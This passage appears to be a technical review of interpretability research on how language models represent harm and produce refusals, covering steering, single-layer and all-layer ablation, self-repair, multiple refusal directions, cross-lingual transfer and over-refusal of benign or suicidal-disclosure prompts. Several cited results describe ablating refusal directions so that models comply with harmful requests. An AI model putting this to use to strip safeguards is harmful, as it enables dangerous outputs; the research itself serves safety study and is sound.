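The harmfulness direction separated refusals from compliant answers best at layer 9, where the two means differed by 0.95 standard deviations. The difference between refusals and compliant answers grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. This difference was nearly orthogonal to the harmfulness direction throughout, with a cosine of at most 0.10 in absolute value except for Tamil at layer 11, where it reached 0.15. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal later, along a different direction.

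The signal's raw length grows 37-fold, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, but the researchers describe layer 18 as an outlier in the length of its activations. The growth is also steady, at about 30% per layer (6.2-fold from layer 4 to layer 11 and 6.0-fold from layer 11 to layer 18). A signal that took up a constant share of a steadily growing stream would produce the same pattern, so these lengths don't show that refusal is relatively stronger at layer 18 than at layer 4.

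The two curves also use different scales. Dividing by the standard deviation removes general growth from the harm curve, but the refusal curve still includes it. This difference may partly explain why the harm curve peaks early and the refusal curve rises late.

The low cosine doesn't depend on length, so it is more reliable. But the two directions come from different token positions, and by the time the verdict appears, refusals and compliant answers already contain different text. Some of the late difference may reflect that text and the words that come next. A low cosine also doesn't show whether one direction leads to the other.

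An intervention gives better evidence that late layers matter. A gradient-based estimate attributed most of the effect on the refusal words to layer 18, where the experts pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it (−8.9). When Kompella and Mahajan halved the attention output at that layer, the model refused 54% of the malicious requests it had answered before and only one of 35 benign ones. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. General growth can't explain this change in behaviour, but the last layer is where any choice of words becomes final, so the intervention doesn't show that refusal is determined there.

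### Adding the signal at one layer

The residual connection carries an added vector forward whether or not any later block uses it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) makes this explicit. If someone adds $\alpha v$ to the activation $h^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$, the activation at the last layer is

$$h^{(L,\alpha)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later blocks write. Without the addition, it would be $h^{(\ell)} + R(0)$. The intervention therefore changes the final activation by $\alpha v + R(\alpha) - R(0)$. If later blocks ignore the vector, then $R(\alpha) = R(0)$ and all of $\alpha v$ arrives. Finding it at the last layer is no evidence that the network did anything with it.

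A vector can also reach the last layer intact and have little effect. Suppose it has a length of 4 in a stream of length 15, and the stream grows to 150 by the last layer. The vector goes from 27% of the stream's length to 2.7%. The final normalisation step divides by the stream's length, so the vector moves the logits much less than it would if the stream had not grown.

Later blocks sometimes remove the signal. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors unrelated to refusal and compared the residual stream with that of an unmodified run. The difference between the two, projected on the added vector, shrank exponentially over later layers. The projection was not normalized, so growth of the stream can't explain the decline, and later blocks must have written output in the direction opposite to the vector.

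Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B during a single forward pass, then used the logit lens to read the log-probability of refusal tokens at later layers.

| Layer | Without the addition | With the addition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

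Adding the vector made refusal tokens about five times as likely at layer 10. Most of this effect remained at layer 12, but it was gone by the output. Adding the vector at several layers extended the effect by only a layer or two.

This result does not settle whether the harm signal persists through later layers. A log-probability of −38 is a probability below $10^{-16}$, so the model was not close to producing a refusal token at that point. A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning next, so the logit lens would show no refusal at the output whether or not the signal had persisted.

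Adding the same vector at layer 10 on every generation step did change the answers. The model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign ones. With a random vector of the same length, it refused about 13% of the malicious requests. In this experiment, the signal may persist through the generated text and through attention to earlier tokens, even if it fades within each forward pass.

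Kompella and Mahajan also varied the layer where they applied the vector, and the share of malicious requests refused fell from 93% at layer 8 to 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They took this to suggest that the model commits to an answer around layers 11 and 12. The fixed strength of the vector may also explain the drop. If activations grow with depth, the same vector is a smaller share of the residual stream at layer 14 than at layer 8.

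The fading in Sarvam-30B doesn't happen in all chat models. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at one layer of Llama 3 8B, refusal became almost certain within a single forward pass. However, they used a different vector and added it at every prompt position.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested whether later blocks use a refusal vector or merely let it pass. They added or subtracted the vector at one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, at every prompt and answer token, then looked for the connections between later blocks that carried the effect. Between 8% and 11% of the later connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the rest carried almost none.

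Most of the important connections led into MLPs, into attention values (the information that a head copies from one position to another) or directly to the output. Almost none led into the parts that determine which positions a head attends to. Freezing every head's attention pattern as it would have been without the vector reduced the effect by only 8.83% on average. In these models, later blocks use the vector and pass on its effect, mainly by changing what attention copies and what the MLPs write.

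### Removing the signal at one layer

All-layer ablation deletes whatever the model writes back, so it can't show whether the model rebuilds a direction. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compared all-layer ablation with removal at a single layer in Qwen2.5 7B, measuring the log-odds of a refusal token at the end of 64 harmful prompts.

| Refusal direction | Mean refusal log-odds | Equivalent probability |
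|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.94 | 99.3% |
| Removed at layer 15 only | −4.06 | 1.7% |
| Removed at all layers | −12.64 | 0.0003% |

Removing the direction at layer 15 makes an immediate refusal unlikely, so the later layers don't rebuild the signal well enough to restore the refusal. Removing it at all layers has about twice the effect on the log-odds. Some of the extra effect may come from deleting what later blocks write back. But removing the direction before layer 15 can also disrupt earlier blocks that read it, and later MLPs may write along it on every prompt, harmful or not. Measuring the projection from layer 16 onward after removing the direction at layer 15 would help separate these explanations.

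The log-odds also exaggerate the change in behaviour. After removal at all layers, the model still refused 6% of requests in one test of full answers and 31% in another, each with 64 prompts.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also tested how well the later layers can produce a refusal from the signal alone. They disabled 3,000 connections before layer 15 that help to write the refusal direction, which lowered the log-odds from 4.94 to −9.73. They then restored only the original projection on the refusal direction at layer 15, leaving the rest of the activation disrupted. The log-odds rose to 4.10, reversing 94% of the drop. This is strong evidence that the later layers of this model can turn the signal at layer 15 into a refusal with little contribution from whatever else the disabled connections wrote.

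The layer at which removal works can vary even within one model. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the harm-related direction at layer 9 did almost nothing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that removing a direction for another category of refusals had a moderate effect at that layer and a similar one at layer 31. Later blocks evidently didn't make up for the removal of this second direction at layer 9, but they may still have been writing the harm-related direction after that layer.

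Some methods intervene at several layers to keep later layers from compensating for the change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a matching vector at successive layers, on the argument that later layers would otherwise move the residual stream back towards its original path. In Siu and colleagues' complement test, the excluded components had some effect in two models, so other blocks may also supply part of a missing signal.

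### Dormant features and self-repair

Language models can partly compensate for damage, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it by comparing what a component contributes directly to the output with how much the output changes when the component is ablated. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing an attention layer made another attention layer contribute more and made MLPs suppress the output less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits.

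Prakash and colleagues studied refusal using sparse autoencoders, which decompose an activation into many learned features, or latents, only a few of which are active at once. They chose latents close to the refusal direction and kept those whose removal affected the probability that the answer would start with "I". This left 110 latents in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating them stopped refusal on 70% of 861 harmful requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active latents stopped no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma.

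Many of the latents in these sets (77 of Llama's 110 and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers left these latents out of the ablation, the number of successful cases fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though an inactive latent contributes nothing and removing it should have no effect. They infer that these latents become active after the others are removed, and help restore the refusal.

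When only the active latents were ablated in Llama, 74% of the silent latents became active on the template's tokens. About 97% of those did so on the marker that begins every text.

Most of Llama's dormant latents are unlikely to be a second detector of harm, because they switch on at the opening marker. Attention can't look ahead, so the activation there doesn't depend on the request that follows. With the same latents ablated, it would be identical for a bomb-making request and a recipe request. Later tokens can still attend to the marker, so these latents could push the model towards refusal in general. When Prakash and colleagues forced such latents on in Gemma, it described meditation as "potentially harmful" and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. Llama produced only incoherent text with repetitions of "no". Gemma's dormant latents switched on at a wider range of tokens, with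 only 16% of the activity at the opening marker, so some of them may respond to the request.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether apparent backups are dormant at all. In four chat models, they studied the choice between "true" and "false" for factual statements. One or two neurons carried over half of the effect on this choice. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of later components changed. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value and 0 for no difference between true and false, the contribution of component $r$ was approximately

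$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and does so more as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Ablating the main neurons weakens the signal, so the opposing components push against it less. This looks like a backup switching on, even though the components were responding to the signal all along.

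Ahmad and colleagues didn't test refusal, but their explanation could apply to it. The attention block that pushes against refusal in Sarvam-30B's last layer may be a counterweight. Prakash and colleagues' silent latents are harder to classify. A sparse autoencoder sets a latent to zero until the activation along its direction is large enough, so a gradual change in the model can look like a sudden switch. Weakening the refusal signal in steps and measuring the activations directly, instead of through the latents, would help to distinguish a counterweight from a backup. A counterweight would change in proportion to the signal from the first step, while a backup would stay inactive until most of the signal was gone.

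Developers can also deliberately train a model to have backup ways of refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ablates all the refusal directions found so far while the model trains on harmful prompts, so that it has to learn another way to refuse.

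## Whether one direction accounts for all refusals

Arditi and colleagues found one direction per model whose removal stops most refusals of harmful requests, but they didn't look for others that might work as well. Their result is also weak evidence about refusals for other reasons, such as when a chat model declines to summarise a file that nobody attached, predict next year's share prices, or talk with someone in distress. Several directions may therefore control the same refusals, and different kinds of refusal may use different directions.

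### Finding directions by gradient descent

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions without averaging activations. They start from a random vector, leave the model's weights unchanged, and use gradient descent to adjust the vector towards three objectives:

- When they ablate the vector, the model should comply with harmful requests.
- When they add it at one layer, the model should refuse harmless requests.
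- Ablating it should barely change the model's answers to harmless requests, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Unlike a difference in means, the resulting vector is chosen entirely for its effects.

In Llama 3 8B, ablating the optimised direction led to harmful compliance on 80.3% of requests, compared with 79.7% for the difference in means. Across the seven models tested, ablating the optimised direction reduced TruthfulQA accuracy by about 40% less on average than ablating the difference in means. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the optimised direction and to 52.8% with the difference in means. Some of the TruthfulQA drop after ordinary ablation must therefore come from information in the difference in means that isn't needed to stop refusals.

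### Concept cones

The same method can search for a concept cone, which contains every non-negative mixture of the basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The basis directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a basis direction would push the model away from refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues apply their three objectives to the basis directions and to random mixtures of them, so that every direction in the cone should control refusal.

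They then drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the effect weakened as the number of dimensions grew, especially for the worst directions in each cone. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones better than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the residual stream has more coordinates in larger models, with 5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

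A cone of refusal directions rules out the claim that only one direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that the model has several ways of refusing. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two coordinates is above 6, with activations of (4, 4) for a harmful request and (0, 0) for a harmless one.

| Direction | Harmful request after ablation | Sum | Harmless request after adding 8 units | Sum |
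|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | (0, 8) | 8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.16 | (4.8, 6.4) | 11.2 |

Every non-negative combination of the two coordinates passes both tests, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its refusals depend on a single number.

### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

If two directions $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, ablating $v$ doesn't change an activation's projection on $r$:

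$$r \cdot \big(x - v\,(v \cdot x)\big) = r\cdot x - (r \cdot v)(v \cdot x) = r \cdot x$$

Removing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged only at the point of the ablation. If a later block takes its input from $v$ and writes along $r$, removing $v$ also weakens that component from there on.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that two refusal directions can interact even when they are orthogonal. They optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn and measured the activations' cosine similarity with the other at the last token of 128 harmful prompts. Each ablation reduced this similarity in later layers.

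They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $v$ has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. The search only approximates this condition, by penalising changes in cosine similarity over the first 90% of layers.

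With this penalty, the researchers found several refusal directions, each nearly independent of the difference in means and of the others. All affected refusal more than random vectors did, but each new direction tended to work less well than the last. This may be because the model has few such directions, or because each added condition makes the search harder.

Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several independent directions at once in Gemma 2 2B, and each added direction stopped more refusals. Ablating four or more stopped more refusals than ablating the difference in means, though the gains then became smaller. Ablating difference-in-means directions from several layers at once gave no such improvement. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that several mechanisms drive it.

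The first conclusion is better supported than the second. In the two-coordinate example, the model would still refuse a request with activation (7, 7) if we ablated either coordinate alone, because the sum would be 7. Ablating both would stop the refusal. The effects of ablations can therefore add up even if both directions feed one mechanism. The effects of ablating the difference-in-means directions don't add up, probably because those directions capture much the same signal at different depths.

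The search may also favour similar directions, because the researchers used the same target answers in every search and produced them by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have made it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested whether refusals for different reasons correspond to different directions. They built 11 categories from four datasets. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice and harmless requests that look harmful. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 benign ones.

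In Gemma 2 9B, cosines between the directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because directions recomputed from different prompts in the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.95. The safety and content-policy directions formed one cluster, and the other four formed another.

Differences between datasets may explain some of the pattern. The direction for CoCoNot safety requests has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the direction for WildGuardMix safety requests, but 0.72 with the direction for CoCoNot questions that have no determinate answer. All the CoCoNot directions use benign prompts from WildGuardMix, so they may share a component that separates the two datasets.

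Topic is a less likely explanation, since every category covers many subjects. The researchers also rewrote the prompts behind some directions, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they turned safety requests into requests for abilities the model lacks, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six conversions had the intended effect.

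### Adding any of the directions

Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma at full strength made it refuse 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of benign ones, up from half of each. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, except for the direction for incomplete requests, which was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rates.

Joad and colleagues describe the similar effects of different refusal directions as a shared control knob. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because all the directions have the same effect once the model refuses everything. At 30% of full strength, Gemma refused 38% of benign requests with the direction for humanising requests and 82% with the direction for professional advice.

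The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. Across 25 harmful requests, every refusal under the direction for humanising requests cited the model's nature or limits, while every refusal under the WildGuardMix safety direction cited safety or ethics. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma said it didn't understand a question about stealing from an old woman. Llama's reasons differed less between directions. Even with the direction for humanising requests, it most often cited safety.

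### Conflicting ablation results

Ablation gave much less uniform results, and two of them seem to conflict. Joad and colleagues write that ablating a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. But their main table shows that ablating the WildGuardMix safety direction in Gemma stopped only 1.8% of refusals. The detailed results in their appendix show that the two figures come from different experiments:

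| Direction ablated in Gemma 2 9B | Tested on | Refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One described only as "safety-derived" | Each category separately | 85–100% in the seven safety and policy categories, 55–66% in the other four |
| WildGuardMix direction, from prompts chosen by Gemma's own behaviour | 227 refused requests from all categories | 1.8% |
| Each of the other ten categories' directions | Same 227 | 0–14.1% |
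| WildGuardMix direction, from prompts chosen by the dataset's refusal labels | Same 227 | 75.8% (95.7% for safety and policy, 25.0% for the rest) |

Another direction from WildGuardMix, also derived from 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts, stopped 75.8% of refusals on the same requests, so the mixed test set isn't the main reason for the low figure. The two methods select prompts differently, but the researchers don't isolate why this matters so much.

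The low figures are poor evidence that each category has its own refusal mechanism. The hate-speech direction stopped only one of 227 refusals, even though the test set drew on all 11 categories, including hate speech. If a direction can't stop refusals in its own category, its failure in other categories doesn't show that refusals there work differently. Adding these directions can still induce refusal, so a vector can push a model towards refusal even if ordinary refusals don't depend on it.

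The main table also gives high figures for a direction that mixes all 11 categories: 69.5% in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. According to the appendix, however, the Qwen figure comes from a direction built only from WildGuardMix, and the other two come from the best of five mixtures restricted to short questions that the model had clearly refused. Simple mixtures with three requests from each category averaged between 35% and 46%. There is still evidence of a shared component, but that evidence depends more on the choice of prompts than the main table suggests.

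The refusals that remain after removing the safety direction are also hard to interpret, because some of them may only reflect that the model had no good answer available. For example, a model can't transcribe a recording it hasn't received, so asking for the recording is sensible with or without a refusal direction.

### Shared and specific latents

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into thousands of latent values $z_j$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then approximately rebuilds the activation by assigning each latent a direction $d_j$ and adding up the active ones:

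$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Researchers then look at the prompts that activate each latent most strongly to guess what it represents.

For each category, the researchers ranked latents by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on benign ones it answered. Adding the average of the top ten latents' directions also induced refusals. Sets of random latents had much weaker effects.

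Seven of the highest-ranked latents, including ones for disinformation and prohibited content, recurred across settings. Another 13 were specific to a category, such as requests for exact predictions or drawings. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared core with a tail of specialised latents. If so, two refusal directions could have similar effects because they share the core, even though their specialised latents make them point different ways.

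The labels describe only roughly what the latents do. One latent responded to requests for malware in one dataset and to requests to transcribe attached media in another. It could represent one reason to decline both or combine unrelated features.

The numerical evidence for the core is weaker. The researchers listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category and reported that all 11 lists shared 893 latents at layer 20. This can't be right, because their table shows that two of those lists share only 767. Even that overlap may be inflated. Few latents are active on any one prompt, so each list could include many that are inactive on both kinds of request. If the ranking breaks ties in a fixed order, the same inactive latents would appear in every list.

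### Transfer across languages and scripts

The evidence for a common direction is stronger across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction substantially increased compliance with harmful requests in all the languages and models tested. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked in the other languages, usually bringing compliance close to or above 90%. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel at the layer and position where they were extracted.

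The requests in this test are translations of one another, so their content is the same in every language. Parallel directions could therefore mean that the model represents refusal, or the harmfulness of the requests, in the same way across languages.

Yoruba was the main exception. Without intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from about 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

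Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests, so that a harmful request produces less of the shared signal. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are compact and far apart. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But Llama rarely refused in Yoruba and complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, so separation by this measure doesn't explain the differences between languages.

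A direction from ordinary text controls refusals less consistently when the same requests are in a different written form. In *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026), removing the Arabic direction stopped 45% to 100% of refusals of rewritten Arabic requests in three Gemma models. Removing the English direction stopped only 29% of refusals of rewritten English requests in Gemma 2 9B and none in Llama 3.2 3B. Random directions had no effect in any of these tests.

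Bin Safi infers that refusal depends on something outside the ordinary direction when a model reads a rewritten script well. The tests are small, with 17 to 46 refusals each. In Llama, removing the English direction stopped only 22% to 30% of refusals even for ordinary English, so the drop to zero is smaller than it first appears. The Gemma 2 9B result is more suggestive, but its 100% and 29% figures come from tests that differ in source language as well as in the kind of rewriting.

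### Unanswerable questions

A model may also decline because it can't answer reliably, which researchers call abstention. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares abstention with safety refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers computed one direction each for questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises, then extracted the main component the three share.

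The cosine between this abstention direction and a safety refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across the models. Adding each direction also produced a different kind of response. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama generated a response that there was no record of such a person with the abstention direction added, and that it couldn't provide the information with the safety direction added.

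Subtracting the abstention direction also stopped most safety refusals. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the subtraction they failed to refuse 72% to 100% of them. Subtracting a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. Removing the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with the safety direction weakened the effect in Qwen and Gemma but did not eliminate it. In Llama, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse hardly changed, from 88% to 87%.

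Overlap at the layer of the intervention therefore can't explain the whole effect. As in the experiment on orthogonal directions, later blocks may combine the two signals. The interventions were also large. In Llama and Qwen, the subtracted vector was 65% as long as a typical activation, and a change that large could affect refusal by a route the model doesn't normally use. Lim and colleagues conclude that the two behaviours are distinct but that changing one can affect the other.

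### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Models sometimes refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts, though these people usually want support, not anything harmful. Goel and colleagues tested whether these refusals use the ordinary refusal direction, which they extracted without material about suicide or self-harm. The direction distinguished disclosures the model refused from those it engaged with at an AUC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B.

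Ablation provides causal evidence that the direction accounts for nearly all explicit refusals in Llama and Phi-4-mini, but not for every failure to engage in Phi-4-mini. In test sets chosen to include many refusals, Llama refused or deflected 30% to 39% of disclosures before the direction was ablated and at most 0.7% afterward. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals fell from between 20% and 31% to at most 0.7%, but 10% to 19% of responses still referred the person elsewhere or failed to engage in some other way.

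In five of the six comparisons, removing refusal raised the share of responses with at least one safety problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. In all six, the models also acknowledged the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. On posts from Reddit, the share of Llama's responses that acknowledged this risk fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. The direction may therefore also carry information that helps the model recognise or discuss the risk.

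### Several mechanisms, or one that many vectors can move

One explanation for these findings is that models have several refusal mechanisms, each able to produce a refusal on its own. Another is that many signals feed one shared mechanism, so a researcher can trigger or block it through many vectors.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* raises the question of whether two refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B share a circuit. On ordinary prompts, one induces language about unsafe content and the other induces deflections in which the model talks about itself. The directions could belong to separate circuits or come from two classifiers that feed a shared refusal circuit. They become effective at different layers, but this doesn't settle the question, because two classifiers feeding one circuit could also finish computing at different layers.

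The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Cheng and colleagues, who traced how later blocks respond to three refusal vectors obtained by different methods. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their effects passed through largely the same connections. The overlap between a smaller circuit for one vector and a larger circuit for another was consistently about 90% or more. The circuit for one vector also worked for the others, while a random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

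This experiment examines how an added vector leads to a refusal. It doesn't show that different kinds of ordinary refusals use the same mechanism, or that they all depend on it. All three vectors were also meant to control the same kind of refusal, so the result may not extend to refusals of unanswerable questions.

For ordinary harmful requests, one shared later mechanism with several inputs fits the evidence better than several separate mechanisms. It explains why very different vectors can induce refusal, why directions transfer so well between languages, and why the effects of ablating independent directions add up. The evidence on other cases is more mixed. Refusals of suicidal disclosures seem to use the same mechanism, at least in two models, but the results on rewritten scripts don't rule out another. Disabling the connections that Cheng and colleagues identified and measuring which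 of these refusals remain would test this more directly than comparing more directions.

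## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

If many signals feed one refusal mechanism, the model's own assessment of harm should be among them. When a model answers a harmful request, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first failure calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a better connection between recognition and refusal. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, and the researchers withdrew their attempt to do so with a probe.

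### Activations at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the template tokens that normally follow the request. Since the request itself is unchanged, refusal seems to form partly at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

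Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered served as two reference groups. Since these differ in both harm and refusal, the informative cases are harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. All of them were plain requests, with no jailbreak techniques. For each activation $h$, one can compare its similarity to the centres of the two reference groups:

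$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the harmful requests the model refused. The two informative groups gave opposite results at the two positions:

| Requests | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
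| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses, while activations at the end of the chat template group by whether the model refuses. They also examined the neighbouring positions, and the last token of the request was the only one where both harmful and harmless requests grouped by harm in every model.

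Shared vocabulary could explain why the harmful requests group together at the end of the request, since both answered and refused ones may mention weapons, for example. It is a less likely explanation for the harmless requests, because models often refuse harmless requests for containing alarming words, and the refused ones still grouped with the other harmless ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) warns that refusals triggered by alarming words can make harm and refusal look more separate than they are. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 59% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, although a harm probe gave them a score of only 0.23.

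Zhao and colleagues raise a rival explanation for the grouping at the template's last token. The activations there might still represent whether a request is harmful, and the model might answer a harmful request because they wrongly represent it as harmless. The correct grouping at the end of the request doesn't rule this out, since the representation could change over the next few tokens.

### How far apart the two directions are

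Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. They found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This fits the idea that several assessments of harm lead to one shared way of refusing.

The low cosine between harmfulness and refusal directions may come partly from measuring them at different token positions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 in gpt-oss-20b between a harmfulness direction from the request and a refusal direction from later in the sequence. A standardised version of the cosine was 0.98 when both directions came from the request, because the two contrasts used overlapping prompts, and 0.49 when both came from the model's written reasoning.

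*HARC* partly controls for position by extracting a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, each direction was similar to its counterpart from the prompt, but the harmfulness and refusal directions from the answer were nearly orthogonal to each other. Position therefore can't explain all of the separation. However, the refusal direction from the answer comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, so it also reflects differences in the text itself.

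The separation also varies by layer in the same model, where the two prompt directions are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. Kompella and Mahajan found almost no overlap at any layer of Sarvam-30B, but they took their refusal direction from the output. If other models resemble Llama, the refusal directions that researchers often take from the middle layers may contain a good deal of harm information.

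### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show what each one represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers.

1. They describe what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and ask the model whether this could cause harm.
2. They tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In ordinary conversation, a harmful request leads to negative opening words and a harmless one to words like "Certainly". Here the pairing is reversed.
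3. They add or subtract one of the directions and record which word the model produces.

The Zhao and colleagues slides illustrate the outcomes with a cake and a bomb:

| What the user wants | No intervention | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

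The evidence is clearer for the harmfulness direction. Adding it makes the model refuse in ordinary conversation but answer affirmatively here. A vector that makes the model treat the request as harmful could produce both effects, which couldn't come from merely making negative words more likely.

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because adding a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". This result counts against the idea that the activations at the end of the template hold only a mistaken assessment of harm.

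In the forum discussion of the paper, a commenter called jamies argued that "No" is an answer to the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer it. If the refusal direction doesn't make the model decline here, perhaps it doesn't control refusal as such. Zhao, the paper's first author, replied that the "refusal rate" plotted for this test is the rate of "No" answers, since the prompt asks for one of two words. Zhao added that the refusal direction mostly carries the signal for producing refusal words.

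The test therefore doesn't show whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline, with "No" as the nearest word the prompt allows, or only promotes negative words. jamies asked what would happen if the prompt didn't prescribe the answers, leaving the model free to decline outright. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would also help distinguish the two, because a vector that only promotes negative words should favour neither label.

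An independent attempt to reproduce the result for the harmfulness direction had mixed success. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding this direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. It initially reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but in a stricter test that matched the vector's length to that of a random direction, it reversed none and pushed the answers slightly towards "safe". The evidence for a distinct harmfulness direction is good in the models Zhao and colleagues tested, but a direction extracted in the same way may not work in other models.

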